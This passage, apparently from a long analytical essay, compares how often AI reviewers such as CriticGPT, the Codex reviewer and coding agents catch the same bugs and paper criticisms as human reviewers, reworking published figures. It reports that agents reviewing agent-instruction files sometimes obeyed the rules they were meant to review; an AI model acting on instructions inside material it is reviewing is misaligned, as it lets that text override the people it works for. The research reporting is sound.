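| ChatGPT | more than contractors, fewer than CriticGPT | most | no figure given |

In a separate chart, five versions of the two models each catch about 60% to 90% of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT on these bugs, even when CriticGPT doesn't use the search procedure.

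The 63% preference has caused some confusion. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives it as the preference over ChatGPT's critiques, while the paper's abstract gives it as the preference over human ones. Both are correct, since the two figures, 62.7% and 62.8%, round to 63%. For the comparison with humans, the paper gives a 69% interval of 60.5% to 65.1%. A 95% interval would run from roughly 58% to 67%, still clearly above half. On planted bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques more than 80% of the time.

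Raters judged each critique as a whole, including its accuracy, length and style, so their preferences don't measure how many more bugs the model found.

Contractors' critiques were far less likely to contain a false criticism, but this doesn't show that each comment was more reliable. Raters recorded whether a critique contained at least one false criticism, and contractors without help wrote fewer comments. If every comment has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, a critique with one comment has a 10% chance of containing a false criticism, and a critique with four has a 34% chance. Even so, McAleese and colleagues call CriticGPT's rate of nitpicks and false criticisms "still quite high". They print one of its critiques of an encryption program and note that at least one comment is false. Someone who doesn't know the encryption library would have to look up every comment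 to find out which are false.

McAleese and colleagues think contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. They also mention the difficulty of some bugs and gaps in contractors' knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries. If shorter reviews were the main reason, contractors missed many bugs because they stopped looking rather than because they were unable to see them. People with more expertise or more reason to be thorough might do considerably better, and McAleese and colleagues say some people could surely outperform the models.

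### Whether CriticGPT finds what contractors find

We can't tell from catch rates alone whether CriticGPT catches the same bugs as the contractors. If the contractors catch 30 of 100 planted bugs and CriticGPT catches 80, the contractors could have caught anywhere from none to all of the 20 bugs that CriticGPT missed.

McAleese and colleagues collected the data needed to determine whether human and model reviewers find the same bugs. Raters compared critiques of the same code and recorded whether each one mentioned the planted bug. But the paper reports only totals, not results for each bug, and OpenAI did not release the dataset.

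The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, but I think this is weak evidence that contractors had little to add. In the same example, if the misses were independent, a contractor and CriticGPT would together catch 86 bugs, only six more than CriticGPT alone. A team could easily lose a gain that small by deleting a few correct comments. The contractors also started from a finished critique, so they may not have searched the code as they would have on their own.

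The way contractors chose the planted bugs further complicates the comparison, because it excluded bugs that the critic always caught but had no corresponding rule for bugs that people always catch. Suppose contractors try equal numbers of easy bugs, which the critic catches 95% of the time, and hard bugs, which it catches 30% of the time. If they keep only the bugs that it misses at least once in three attempts, 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of the easy bugs and 1 − 0.3³ = 97% of the hard ones remain. The critic would have caught 62.5% of the original bugs, but it catches only 38% of the remaining ones.

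This selection puts the models at a disadvantage, so it might have reduced their lead over contractors. It also removes many bugs that both people and models would have found easily, which makes their overlap look smaller. But contractors checked many of the bugs against ChatGPT or an early CriticGPT, and the final CriticGPT had trained on bugs from the same process, which gave it an advantage on the planted bugs. The net effect on the comparison is therefore unclear. The training may also have created new blind spots. Without the search procedure, CriticGPT tended to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

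The natural bugs have the opposite bias. A person had already found every one of them, so the set contains no bugs that people always miss, but it can be used to estimate how many human-found bugs the models also find. Raters could see the description of the known bug and called a critique comprehensive only if it left out no clear and severe problem, so a comprehensive critique should normally include that bug. The five model versions wrote comprehensive critiques for roughly 45% to 70% of the natural bugs. They probably found at least that share of the human-found bugs, since a critique that included the known bug was not comprehensive if it left out another severe problem. But the results give no reason to assume that a model finds everything a person finds.

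Another test comes closer to measuring what a model adds after a person has reviewed the work. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using its critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

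The 24% and 6% figures don't show that the model adds four times as much as a second person. The 24% applies to answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, whereas the 6% appears to apply to "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT reported problems in a quarter of the answers, it would have led contractors to serious problems in 0.25 × 24% = 6% of all answers, the same as the second person. The paper doesn't give the actual proportion. Some contractors may also have lowered their ratings because they believed a false criticism. Still, the test shows that a model can find serious problems in work that a person has approved.

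McAleese and colleagues found less benefit on hard programming problems. They gave contractors two solutions to a problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and asked them to pick the correct one within 20 minutes without running the code. Contractors did worse as the problems got harder, and critiques from an early critic did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because the solutions took many attempts to generate, while the critic had only one attempt at reviewing each. But the result also fits with people and models missing many of the same bugs when the bugs are hard enough.

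Even two models from the same family can miss different bugs. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to judge only whether code contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. The bugs a model misses therefore depend on what it is trained and asked to do, as well as on which model it is.

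### Critics for other models

Many later critic models give their comments to another model instead of a person. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic by rewarding it when a second model used its feedback to correct a program. No human rated the critiques. Repeated rounds of criticism and revision raised scores on difficult coding benchmarks by up to 106.1% in relative terms, slightly more than doubling them, though the absolute gain could be small if the starting score was low.

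Training a model to criticise code can also make it better at writing code, but it doesn't replace training in writing code. In *Critique-Coder* (2025), a small model trained on both scored 2.4 points higher on a coding benchmark than one trained only by ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on criticism alone gave worse results than ordinary reinforcement learning.

Other critics comment while the code is still in progress. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a small critic advises a larger coding agent every five or ten steps. The critic raised six agents' success rates on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems, by 5.6% to 16.0%. Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025), in *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, describe a similar critic in Google's coding agent Jules that reviews every proposed change before the user sees it.

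These experiments mostly measure whether the final program works, so they provide little evidence about overlap with human reviewers. The choice of reward probably affects that overlap, though. A critic rewarded for successful corrections can make points that no person would have thought of, unlike one trained to imitate people. But it gets no reward for pointing out confusing code that passes every test, which a human reviewer may well complain about.

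### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

OpenAI has also built a critic for everyday code review as part of its coding system, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was not suitable for practical use. CriticGPT saw only a short answer, whereas the new reviewer can read the whole code base and run code. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Reading the code base and running code helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and special training improved it further.

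The Codex reviewer is supposed to leave some possible bugs unmentioned. Trębacz and colleagues want a comment to appear only when its expected benefit is positive:

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose it takes five minutes to check a comment and a false alarm wastes another ten. If missing a real bug would waste an hour, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. If missing the bug would waste only ten minutes, the chance has to be above 75%. A reviewer that follows this rule will leave out many minor points that a human would raise, even when it is probably right about them. OpenAI's choice of threshold would then partly explain low coverage of human comments.

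Trębacz and colleagues measure how many known bugs the reviewer finds. These bugs came from comments that an earlier machine reviewer made and people confirmed, so the test mostly measures overlap between two generations of machine reviewer. It provides little evidence about bugs that only people notice, and any other bugs the new reviewer finds don't count toward its score.

The reviewer found more of these known bugs in human-written code than in code that Codex had written. The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so it may overlook some of the same mistakes in both roles. The two sets of code may also differ in difficulty, and Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes by itself. Authors change the code after 46% of its comments on Codex's pull requests and 53% of its comments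 on human ones. These percentages roughly indicate how useful the comments are, but they can't show which bugs the reviewer missed or whether a human would have caught them.

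## Human and machine comments on real code changes

CriticGPT reviewed short answers, many with planted bugs. To study ordinary software projects, researchers can compare people's existing comments on pull requests with a model's comments on the same pull requests. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) made this comparison by hand in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*.

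The researchers started with 739 human comments on 240 merged pull requests from popular Java and Python projects. They discarded 292 comments that were unclear or recommended no change, such as thank-yous, and classified the other 447, which came from 179 pull requests. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo, a ChatGPT model from 2023, to review the files these comments were about. For each file, the model got the old version, the changed lines and an instruction to list any issues or answer "none". It did not see the other files, the pull request's description or the discussion.

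ChatGPT matched 45 of the 447 human comments (10%), making the same recommendation for the same place in the code. In another 58 cases it noticed the same type of issue in the same place but was vague about it or suggested a different fix, and including these partial matches raises the figure to 23%. Kim and colleagues' matching rule doesn't require the same fix, so a figure comparable to theirs would lie between 10% and 23%.

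The match rate varied little between broad categories. It was 8% for the 266 comments about refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 10% for comments about logging and about object design. Narrower categories differed more. Of those that Crupi and colleagues single out, the best matched was fixing typos in documentation, where ChatGPT matched between a third and two thirds of the suggestions. It matched none of the seven suggestions to rename a method, and none of those to correct an `if` condition or improve an error message. The researchers retried these last three categories with prompts that told ChatGPT what kind of problem to look for. It answered "ok" every time, so the earlier misses were not just due to it focusing on other issues.

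### What ChatGPT added

ChatGPT wrote 1,290 comments, nearly three times as many as the human reviewers, and 1,189 of them did not match any human comment, even partially. Crupi and colleagues judged a random sample of these.

| Verdict on the unmatched comment | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 115 | 39% |
| Not meaningful | 68 | 23% |
| Generic, such as a request to double-check the change | 86 | 29% |
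| Too dependent on knowledge of the project to judge | 23 | 8% |

If the sample is representative, about 470 of ChatGPT's extra comments were meaningful, roughly as many as the humans had made in total. But the researchers did not work on these projects. They counted a comment as meaningful if it deserved a developer's consideration, so many of the 470 would not point out bugs.

Some were, though. One pull request to Certbot, a program that manages security certificates for websites, shortens two lists of domain names if they are too long. The block for failed domains contains this line:

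`renewed_domains_str = failed_domains_str[:16_000]`

In a Certbot code change, a copying mistake makes the shortened list of failed domains overwrite the list of renewed ones. The human review missed the mistake, but ChatGPT pointed out that the code assigns the same variable twice, which a reviewer can notice without knowing anything about Certbot.

### Why the overlap is low

Crupi and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT matched few human comments because it saw too little of each project. For 155 pull requests, they added the title, the description, every changed file and as many imported files as would fit. Matches with human comments fell from 10% to 4%, and ChatGPT approved 56% of the pull requests without raising any issue, up from 4%. The extra material made GPT-4 Turbo a worse reviewer, but context may still matter. Some of what human reviewers know isn't in any file, and one relevant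 line is easy to overlook among thousands.

Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, had more success by choosing the extra code carefully. In one of their examples, a new function calls `EventsV1alpha1()`, and the reviewer asks whether it should use the newer `V1beta1`. Nothing in the changed lines looks wrong, and a model given only those lines instead recommends checking that a build exists before deleting it. When the model is also given a similar function that uses `V1beta1`, from another file in the same pull request, it recommends `V1beta1` too.

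Sun and colleagues measured the effect on 1,438 changes to Go code by having a second model revise the code according to each comment. They counted a review as successful if at least one revision was identical to the human programmer's final code.

| Comments given to the second model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model's most important issue only | 17.15% |
| All the issues the model listed | 21.83% |
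| All issues, with the surrounding function and similar code as context | 25.59% |
| The lists written with and without that context, combined | 28.00% |
| The human reviewer's comment | 36.09% |

The improvement from the first row to the second shows that some of the disagreement is about priorities. Of 100 human comments that Sun and colleagues inspected, 97 each raised only one concern. A model that has to pick one concern will often raise a different one, even if it also found the one the human raised.

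Human reviewers also write comments that don't point out flaws. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, classified the opening comments of 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI agents' opening comments pointed out a defect or suggested an improvement. When people reviewed human-written code, they used 31% of their opening comments to try to understand the change, for example by asking why the author was removing a mock credential. Crupi and colleagues had discarded comments that recommended no change, so such questions explain little of their 10% figure. In unfiltered reviews, these questions would lower the overlap further.

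Overlap is lowest for text whose correctness depends heavily on what a project's maintainers want. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied changes to the files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. These files are prose, so no test can show that they are wrong. Three agents with access to the whole code base reviewed 446 pull requests. Of 1,912 human criticisms that the researchers had checked, OpenCode covered 3.9%, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%.

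Yang, He and Zhou conclude that agents miss questions of judgment, such as whether a rule should exist at all. Their breakdown by category only partly supports this. OpenCode covered five of the 98 objections to unwarranted rules, slightly above its average rate, but only two of the 76 criticisms of formatting, which require little inside knowledge. The agents also load these files as instructions, so in several cases they obeyed the rules they were supposed to be reviewing.

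Agents match more human comments on ordinary code. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned human comments on 184 pull requests into tests that check whether the problem has been fixed. A coding agent then revised the code using only a machine's review. The revised code passed 32.1% of the tests with Claude Code's reviews and 23.1% with PR-Agent's, an open-source tool. Four tools together reached 41.5%, according to Yang, He and Zhou. This method leaves out comments that can't be turned into tests, including many about design and readability, so the higher figures don't show that newer tools have closed most of the gap.

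It is also unclear how much of the gap is specific to machines. Crupi and colleagues compared ChatGPT only with the original reviewers, so there is no overlap between two human reviewers to compare with its 10%. If two programmers reviewing the same change overlapped by only about a quarter, as two reviewers of a scientific paper do, ChatGPT's result would still be low, but the gap would be much smaller than a comparison with 100% suggests.

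### Adding valid machine comments to the reference list

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, found that human review comments don't include most of the flaws in a code change, so a low match rate with them is not a fair measure of what a model misses. They selected 200 pull requests from 50 popular projects in ten programming languages and condensed the review discussions into 391 comments about confirmed problems. Six models then reviewed the same changes using two review systems. Eighty software engineers checked the results, with at least two judging each comment.

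The engineers confirmed 1,114 additional comments, which brought the total to 1,505. The original 391 human comments make up 26% of that total. If they had been used as the answer key, all 1,114 additions would have counted as false alarms.

This doesn't mean that human reviewers overlook three quarters of the serious problems, because the engineers checked whether comments were correct, not whether they were important. Of the 1,505 comments, 626 concern maintainability or readability. The human comments also came from one revision of each pull request, so the reviewers may have raised some of the missing points at another stage.

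Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of the six models had found each problem.

| Models that found the problem | Comments |
|---|---|
| None (only the human reviewers) | 360 |
| One | 1,027 |
| Two | 107 |
| Three | 11 |
| Four or more | 0 |

The models' combined lists included only 31 of the 391 problems in the human comments (8%). Only 10% of the 1,145 problems that the models found appeared in more than one model's list.

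Longer lists would have overlapped more. In a later test, five of the models commented on every changed passage separately, without any extra code, and each covered between 27% and 47% of the 1,505 comments. These shares add up to 182%, so two or more models must have found at least a fifth of the problems, compared with 8% in the table. The models also made many comments that matched nothing on the list. GPT-5.2 covered the most problems, but only 7% of its comments matched. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an agent, 40% of its comments matched, though it covered only 10% of the problems. Some of the unmatched comments may also be valid, since the larger list is still incomplete.

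### Bugs caught by people, agents or both

Another way to avoid relying on every human comment is to start from confirmed bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built the benchmark CRBugBench from the histories of 98 open-source projects. It contains 500 bugs that reviewers caught before the change was merged and 500 that they missed, which were reported and fixed later. Agents reviewed the pull requests that had introduced these bugs. They weren't told that there was a bug to find, but they could read the code base and run the program. Three language models then judged whether any of an agent's five top-ranked comments described the bug.

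The best agent used Claude Opus 5. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, at a cost of about $3 and ten minutes per review. Its overall rate was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for an agent using Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. Since the benchmark records whether the original reviewers caught each bug, the 1,000 bugs can be divided as follows:

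| | Agent caught it | Agent missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers caught it | 398 | 102 |
| Reviewers missed it | 321 | 179 |

Human reviewers and the agent together caught 82.1% of the bugs. As a second check, the agent would have caught 321 of the 500 bugs the reviewers missed. Reviewers checking after the agent would have caught 102 of the 281 bugs it missed.

If people and the agent had missed bugs independently, 0.5 × 0.281 = 14% of the bugs would have got past both. The actual share is 18%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17. The agent was therefore somewhat more likely to miss a bug that people had missed than one they had found, but it still found most of the bugs that people missed.

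Yang and colleagues chose the even split between caught and missed bugs, so it doesn't show that reviewers catch half of all bugs. As with the natural bugs in the CriticGPT tests, the set includes only bugs that people eventually found. The two halves also come from different records, which could explain some of the correlation. For the missed bugs, the researchers had to trace a later repair back to the change that caused the bug, an error-prone step. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. The agent with Claude Opus 5 wrote about six comments per pull request, and it succeeded if one of the top five described the known bug.

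### When agents miss bugs

Agents were worse at finding bugs in large changes, in changes that mixed several kinds of files, and in pull requests meant to fix a bug. They were better at finding severe bugs and bugs visible in the changed lines. With other factors held constant, visibility multiplied the odds of detection by 2.6. If a bug that depends on code elsewhere has a 50% chance of detection, a similar bug visible in the changed lines has a 72% chance.

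This matters most in large company code bases. Yang and colleagues also collected 800 bugs from two proprietary code bases, where only 22.8% were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Catch rates were up to 25.5% lower on the proprietary code. Visibility accounts for a fifth of the difference. Training data may explain another part, since models may have seen some of the open-source projects but not the company's code.

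Agents that missed a bug had usually opened the file containing it. The six strongest models opened that file in 95.6% of their reviews but correctly described the bug in only 56.2%. Across all models, only about 8% of the agents' steps ran code, so they mostly judged programs by reading them. In one pull request to Selenium, a browser automation tool, a condition didn't do what a code comment and the description said it should, but every model accepted it.

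Human reviewers were better than the agents at catching bugs that affected maintainability, but worse at severe bugs and reliability problems.

### How often developers accept machine comments

A correct comment improves the code only if someone acts on it. Zhong and colleagues studied 300 open-source projects in which reviewers could propose replacement code for particular lines. They counted a suggestion as adopted if the merged code was closer to the suggestion than to the original.

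| | AI agents | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 88,011 | 25,673 |
| Adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Adopted, among suggestions about defects | 16.7% | 53.7% |
| Approximate number adopted | 14,600 | 14,500 |

Developers adopted almost the same number of suggestions from agents as from humans, but they left about 73,000 agent suggestions unused, compared with 11,000 human ones. The gap is just as wide for suggestions about defects, so it can't be explained by agents making a larger share of their suggestions about style.

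Low adoption doesn't prove that the other suggestions were wrong, because an author can easily ignore an agent, whereas a human reviewer can withhold approval until the author responds. Between 85% and 87% of agent-initiated conversations ended after the first comment. The data also stop in November 2025, before the newer models in CRBugBench came out.

The figures for tools used in industry are higher, but they measure different things. Yang, He and Zhou cite a precision of about 75% for BitsAI-CR, a resolution rate of about 40% for AutoCommenter, and a claim that 71% of GitHub Copilot's comments are actionable. Precision is the share of comments that are correct, and a comment can be actionable without anyone acting on it. Only AutoCommenter's resolution rate measures something close to acceptance, and it is slightly below the rates for OpenAI's Codex reviewer.

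Accepted comments still take time to read and deal with. Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but also reported faulty, unnecessary and irrelevant ones. On average, the pull requests took longer to close.

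## How often human and machine reviewers of a paper raise the same criticism

Crupi and colleagues had only one set of human comments on each code change, so they couldn't tell whether a second programmer would have matched more of them than ChatGPT did. Papers are easier to study because journals and conferences send each one to several people, who usually review it separately, so researchers can compare a machine reviewer with a second human. In the large studies so far, machines overlap with human reviewers at least as much as human reviewers overlap with one another. But the shared criticisms can differ greatly even when the rates of overlap are similar.

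### GPT-4 and a second human

Liang and colleagues made the first large comparison in 2023 and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2024. GPT-4 commented on 3,096 papers from 15 *Nature*-family journals and 1,709 submissions to ICLR. The table gives the average share of one reviewer's comments that another reviewer of the same paper also made.

| Papers | GPT-4's comments, matched by one human | A human's comments, matched by another human |
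|---|---|---|
| *Nature* family | 30.85% | 28.58% |
| ICLR, all | 39.23% | 35.25% |
| ICLR, accepted for a talk (top 5% of accepted papers) | 30.63% | 23.54% |
| ICLR, accepted as a "spotlight" (top 25%) | 32.12% | 24.52% |
| ICLR, rejected | 47.09% | 43.80% |

In every row, GPT-4's overlap with a human is slightly higher than the overlap between two humans. Among the *Nature*-family journals, GPT-4's overlap with a human ranged from 15.58% at *Communications Materials* to 39.16% at *Nature*, and the overlap between two humans largely followed the same pattern. The shuffled baseline showed that GPT-4 did not get these results by writing the same review for every paper.

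The study reports inconsistent figures for rejected papers. Its abstract gives 43.80% as GPT-4's overlap with humans, but its results section gives 43.80% as the overlap between two humans and 47.09% as GPT-4's overlap with humans.

Liang and colleagues suggest that overlap is higher for rejected papers because they have more obvious flaws. Another possible reason is that reviewers list more criticisms when they want to reject a paper, which gives each of GPT-4's comments more chances to match one, even if the flaws are no more obvious. Either effect would also raise the overlap between two human reviewers, which was indeed higher for rejected papers.

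Studies of published papers probably underestimate the overlap for submissions in general. *Nature*-family journals don't release the reviews of papers they reject, so studies of these journals cover only accepted papers. If the ICLR pattern holds elsewhere, human and machine reviewers would agree more often on the weaker papers that journals reject.

Liang and colleagues also asked 308 researchers about GPT-4's feedback on their own papers. More than 70% said it at least partly matched what they considered the significant issues, and 35% called the match considerable or substantial. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with written reviews, because the participants were volunteers and compared the feedback with their own impressions of their work.

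Even identical overlap rates wouldn't show that GPT-4 and human reviewers emphasise the same problems, as *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) points out.

### Forty-five scientists and 82 papers

GPT-4 had only the text of each paper. Kim and colleagues tested the three agents described earlier, which were much better equipped. Each agent wrote one review per paper, with at most five items.

The researchers chose papers that had public reviews and whose authors had posted the manuscript before review. The second condition matters because a machine that reads only the published version cannot find flaws that the authors already fixed in response to reviewers. Of the 82 papers, 38 were in the physical sciences, 30 in the biological sciences and 14 in the health sciences. All but nine appeared in *Nature Communications*.

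Kim and colleagues then recruited 45 scientists from 25 institutions and gave them papers from their own subfields. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 items from the human and machine reviews. They judged whether each item was correct, then whether a correct item was significant, and then whether it came with enough evidence. Kim and colleagues call an item "fully positive" if it is correct, has the highest significance rating and comes with enough evidence.

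GPT-5.4 did the matching. After correction for its estimated errors, the results were as follows:

| Items compared | Different target | Same target, different criticism | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 88.3% | 8.4% | 3.4% |
| A human and a machine reviewer | 80.1% | 14.8% | 5.1% |
| Two different machine reviewers | 58.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

Kim and colleagues also calculated how much of a human review the other reviewers covered.

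| Compared with a human's items | Items with the same target | Items with the same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One machine reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three machine reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

A machine review matches about as many of a human reviewer's criticisms as a second human review does, although it averages only 4.2 items and a human review averages 8.8. Each machine item is therefore more likely to match one of the human's, which is why the rate for human-machine pairs is 1.5 times the rate for human-human pairs. Both rates are uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero.

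The machines' lists are short partly because the prompt limited them to significant issues, with the most important first. A human review can also include questions about wording or suggestions for another experiment. If the human reviewers had also been limited to their five most important points, two human reviews might have overlapped more.

### The same part of the paper, a different complaint

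Machine reviewers are much better at finding the places that humans criticise than at making the same criticisms. When a machine criticised the same place as a human, it made the same criticism 42% of the time (27.1 / 64.2), compared with 59% for two humans (25.8 / 43.8).

In a hypothetical paper on a new drug, a human and a machine review might both criticize the paragraph about how the researchers chose their patients. The human's criticism is that the patients are too young to represent people who usually get the disease, while the machine's is that the researchers don't report how many patients dropped out. Although both criticisms concern the same paragraph, fixing one problem would not fix the other.

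The format of the machine reviews may explain part of this gap. Kim and colleagues told the agents to support each item with several quotations and to comment on each quotation in five to seven sentences. One item could therefore refer to a passage in the main text, a function in the code and an outside source. A brief human comment about any of these has a good chance of sharing a target with the item, even if the two reviewers have different concerns.

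Human and machine reviewers sometimes criticise entirely different things. For the paper on simulating molecules, the agent's criticism came from reading and running the code, where it traced a central step. The human reviewer relied on knowing what others in the field do. This reviewer wanted Figure 2 to include a comparison with a commonly used simulation method, and also asked whether the technique would work with a more demanding way of calculating electron behaviour.

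### Why most machine items have a match and most human items don't

In the same study, 74.0% of the machine reviewers' items matched something in at least one human review, although one machine reviewer covered only about 27% of a human reviewer's items. The first figure is higher because it compares a short machine review with all the human reviews of the paper.

A typical paper in the study had three human reviews with about 26 items in total, and each machine review had about four. At a pair rate of 5.1%, about five of the 26 × 4 = 104 possible pairs match. Five pairs are enough to cover three of the machine's four items (75%) but at most five of the 26 human items (19%).

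The reported coverage of 27% is higher than this calculation allows. The most likely reason is that GPT-5.4's matching errors inflate coverage more than the pair rate, and the correction barely changes a figure of 27%. Kim and colleagues also give every paper equal weight when they average coverage, while papers with long reviews have the most influence on the pair rate. The true coverage is probably somewhat below 27%.

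The same problem probably inflates the human-human figure even more, because a human's list is about twice as long as a machine's. So although the two figures are close (25.8% and 27.1%), the machine could actually agree with humans more often than humans agree with each other, which would match the pair rates. That would be a disadvantage for anyone who wants the machine to find something new.

The two large studies also measure coverage in opposite directions. Liang and colleagues' 30.85% is the share of GPT-4's comments that one human also made, while Kim and colleagues' 27.1% is the share of a human's items that one machine also made. The newer 74.0% is most comparable to the share of GPT-4's comments that at least one human also made, which was 57.55% for *Nature*-family papers and 77.18% for ICLR papers, though the matching rules differ.

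### Criticisms that only a machine made

The remaining 26.0% of machine items (95% interval 15.9% to 34.5%), or about one per machine review, had no human match. The scientists judged 81.8% of these unmatched items correct and 48.1% fully positive, so for roughly every second paper, the machine review contains a new criticism that they rated fully positive.

In one case, GPT-5.2 reviewed a paper that used neural networks to calculate the behaviour of electrons in solids. It found that a formula in the main text was ambiguous and didn't clearly agree with the published algorithm. It then checked the code, which supported two versions of the calculation, and readers couldn't tell which one the researchers had used. None of the other human or machine reviewers had checked this.

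A fourth human reviewer would probably raise more new criticisms than a machine limited to five items, mostly because the human's list would be longer. If each of three human reviewers independently covered 25.8% of the fourth reviewer's items, together they would cover 1 − 0.742³ = 59%. The other 41%, or three to four items in a review of average length, would be new. Even more would be new if the three reviewers tended to cover the same obvious items. This estimate counts new items regardless of their quality, and human reviews include many small points.

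Agreement with a human was a poor test of whether a machine's criticism was correct. The scientists considered 84.4% of the matched machine items correct, compared with 81.8% of the unmatched ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Humans and machines must therefore sometimes make the same mistaken criticism, unless the matching or the scientists' ratings are wrong. An editor who discarded every unmatched machine item would mostly be discarding criticisms that the scientists considered correct.

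Among correct criticisms, 63.5% of those raised by both human and machine reviewers were highly significant, compared with 57.6% of those raised only by the machine. The difference is real but modest, and it gives editors little reason to ignore those from the machine alone.

Times Higher Education reports that King and Worthington (2026) compared 134 human reviews with reviews by Claude Opus, and that former journal editors who judged ten of the pairs preferred the machine's review 87% of the time. These preferences don't show whether the two reviews in a pair named the same flaws.

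### What a second and third machine reviewer add

Different machine reviewers repeat each other's criticisms far more than human reviewers do. An item from one machine's review matches a given item from another machine's review 20.9% of the time. Because each review has about four items, an item has on average 0.9 matches in another machine's review. The average between two human reviews is 0.3, even though human reviews are twice as long.

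Machine reviewers repeat one another's criticisms, which limits what authors gain from adding more of them. Three machines together covered 46.3% of a human's items, compared with the 61% expected if each had covered 27.1% independently.

| Human items covered | One machine | Three machines, if independent | Three machines, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same target | 64.2% | 95% | 83.0% |
| Same criticism | 27.1% | 61% | 46.3% |
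| Same criticism, fully positive human items only | 36.3% | 74% | 59.2% |

Some of the shortfall would occur even if the machines were not particularly similar to each other, because some criticisms are more obvious than others. But then we would expect human reviewers to share the obvious criticisms too, and they rarely do.

The three agents also had the same prompt, which listed six criteria in order of importance, starting with flaws serious enough to prevent publication, and asked for the most important problems. Human reviewers get journal instructions too, but they have different habits, and editors often select them for different expertise. Kim and colleagues did not test different prompts, such as one about statistics and another about earlier work, which could show how much of the repetition comes from the models themselves.

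The 20.9% figure may be too high. The prompt also told each agent to make its five items mutually exclusive, yet GPT-5.4 classified 13.5% of the pairs within a single machine review as matches, even after correction. Either the agents often ignored the instruction, or GPT-5.4 sometimes treats two related criticisms as the same. If the second explanation is right, part of the apparent agreement between different machines is also false. Kim and colleagues interpret the lower rate within a review as a sign that each agent deliberately spreads its items over different parts of the paper.

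Two items in the same human review matched 6.0% of the time, compared with 3.4% for items by different humans. Some reviewers probably raise the same concern several times, especially in a long review.

The amount of repetition also differs from what Zhang and colleagues found in code, where 90% of the confirmed problems appeared in only one of the six models' lists. Those models had not all been asked for their five most important points about the whole work. A limit on the number of items may concentrate reviews on the same few problems, and code changes may contain more separate details to criticise. The evidence isn't enough to say that models generally repeat each other more on papers than on code.

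### Longer machine reviews

Fichtl and colleagues tested language-model reviewers with little or no limit on review length. GPT-5 and two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, reviewed papers from ICLR 2026 and *Nature Communications* without web search. For ICLR, the researchers saved the submissions before revised versions replaced them, so the models and humans reviewed the same text. GPT-5's ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews.

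The comparison covers only weaknesses. Fichtl and colleagues considered counting praise too, but found that vague praise matched too easily. In one case, a positive remark by Llama matched six separate human comments.

| Share of human weaknesses covered | GPT-5 | Another human |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 52% | 27% |
| *Nature Communications* | 33% | 14% |

GPT-5 covers roughly twice as much as a human reviewer, but most of that lead disappears after the length adjustment described earlier. With that adjustment, the other two models are also near the human baseline. A long list is still useful to an author who wants to know every possible objection before submitting a paper, if they have time to check the extra comments.

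The adjusted result appears less favourable to machines than Kim and colleagues' finding that an agent's four items cover as much as a human's nine. This may be because Kim and colleagues' agents chose their most important items, whereas the adjustment does not let GPT-5 choose. The agents also used newer models and could read the supplementary files and code.

Kim and colleagues test list length more directly in PeerReview Bench, a benchmark they built from 78 of their papers. The benchmark measures how many of the fully positive human items a machine reviewer also raises. A model decides which items match, to save experts' time.

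| Reviewing system | Model | Items per review | Good human items covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' agent, limit of 5 | GPT-5.4 | 3.6 | 26.6% |
| The same agent, limit of 15 | GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 42.3% |
| Kim and colleagues' agent, limit of 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.7 | 39.0% |
| OpenAIReview, no limit | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.6 | 41.0% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer, no limit | not given | 11.1 | 45.4% |

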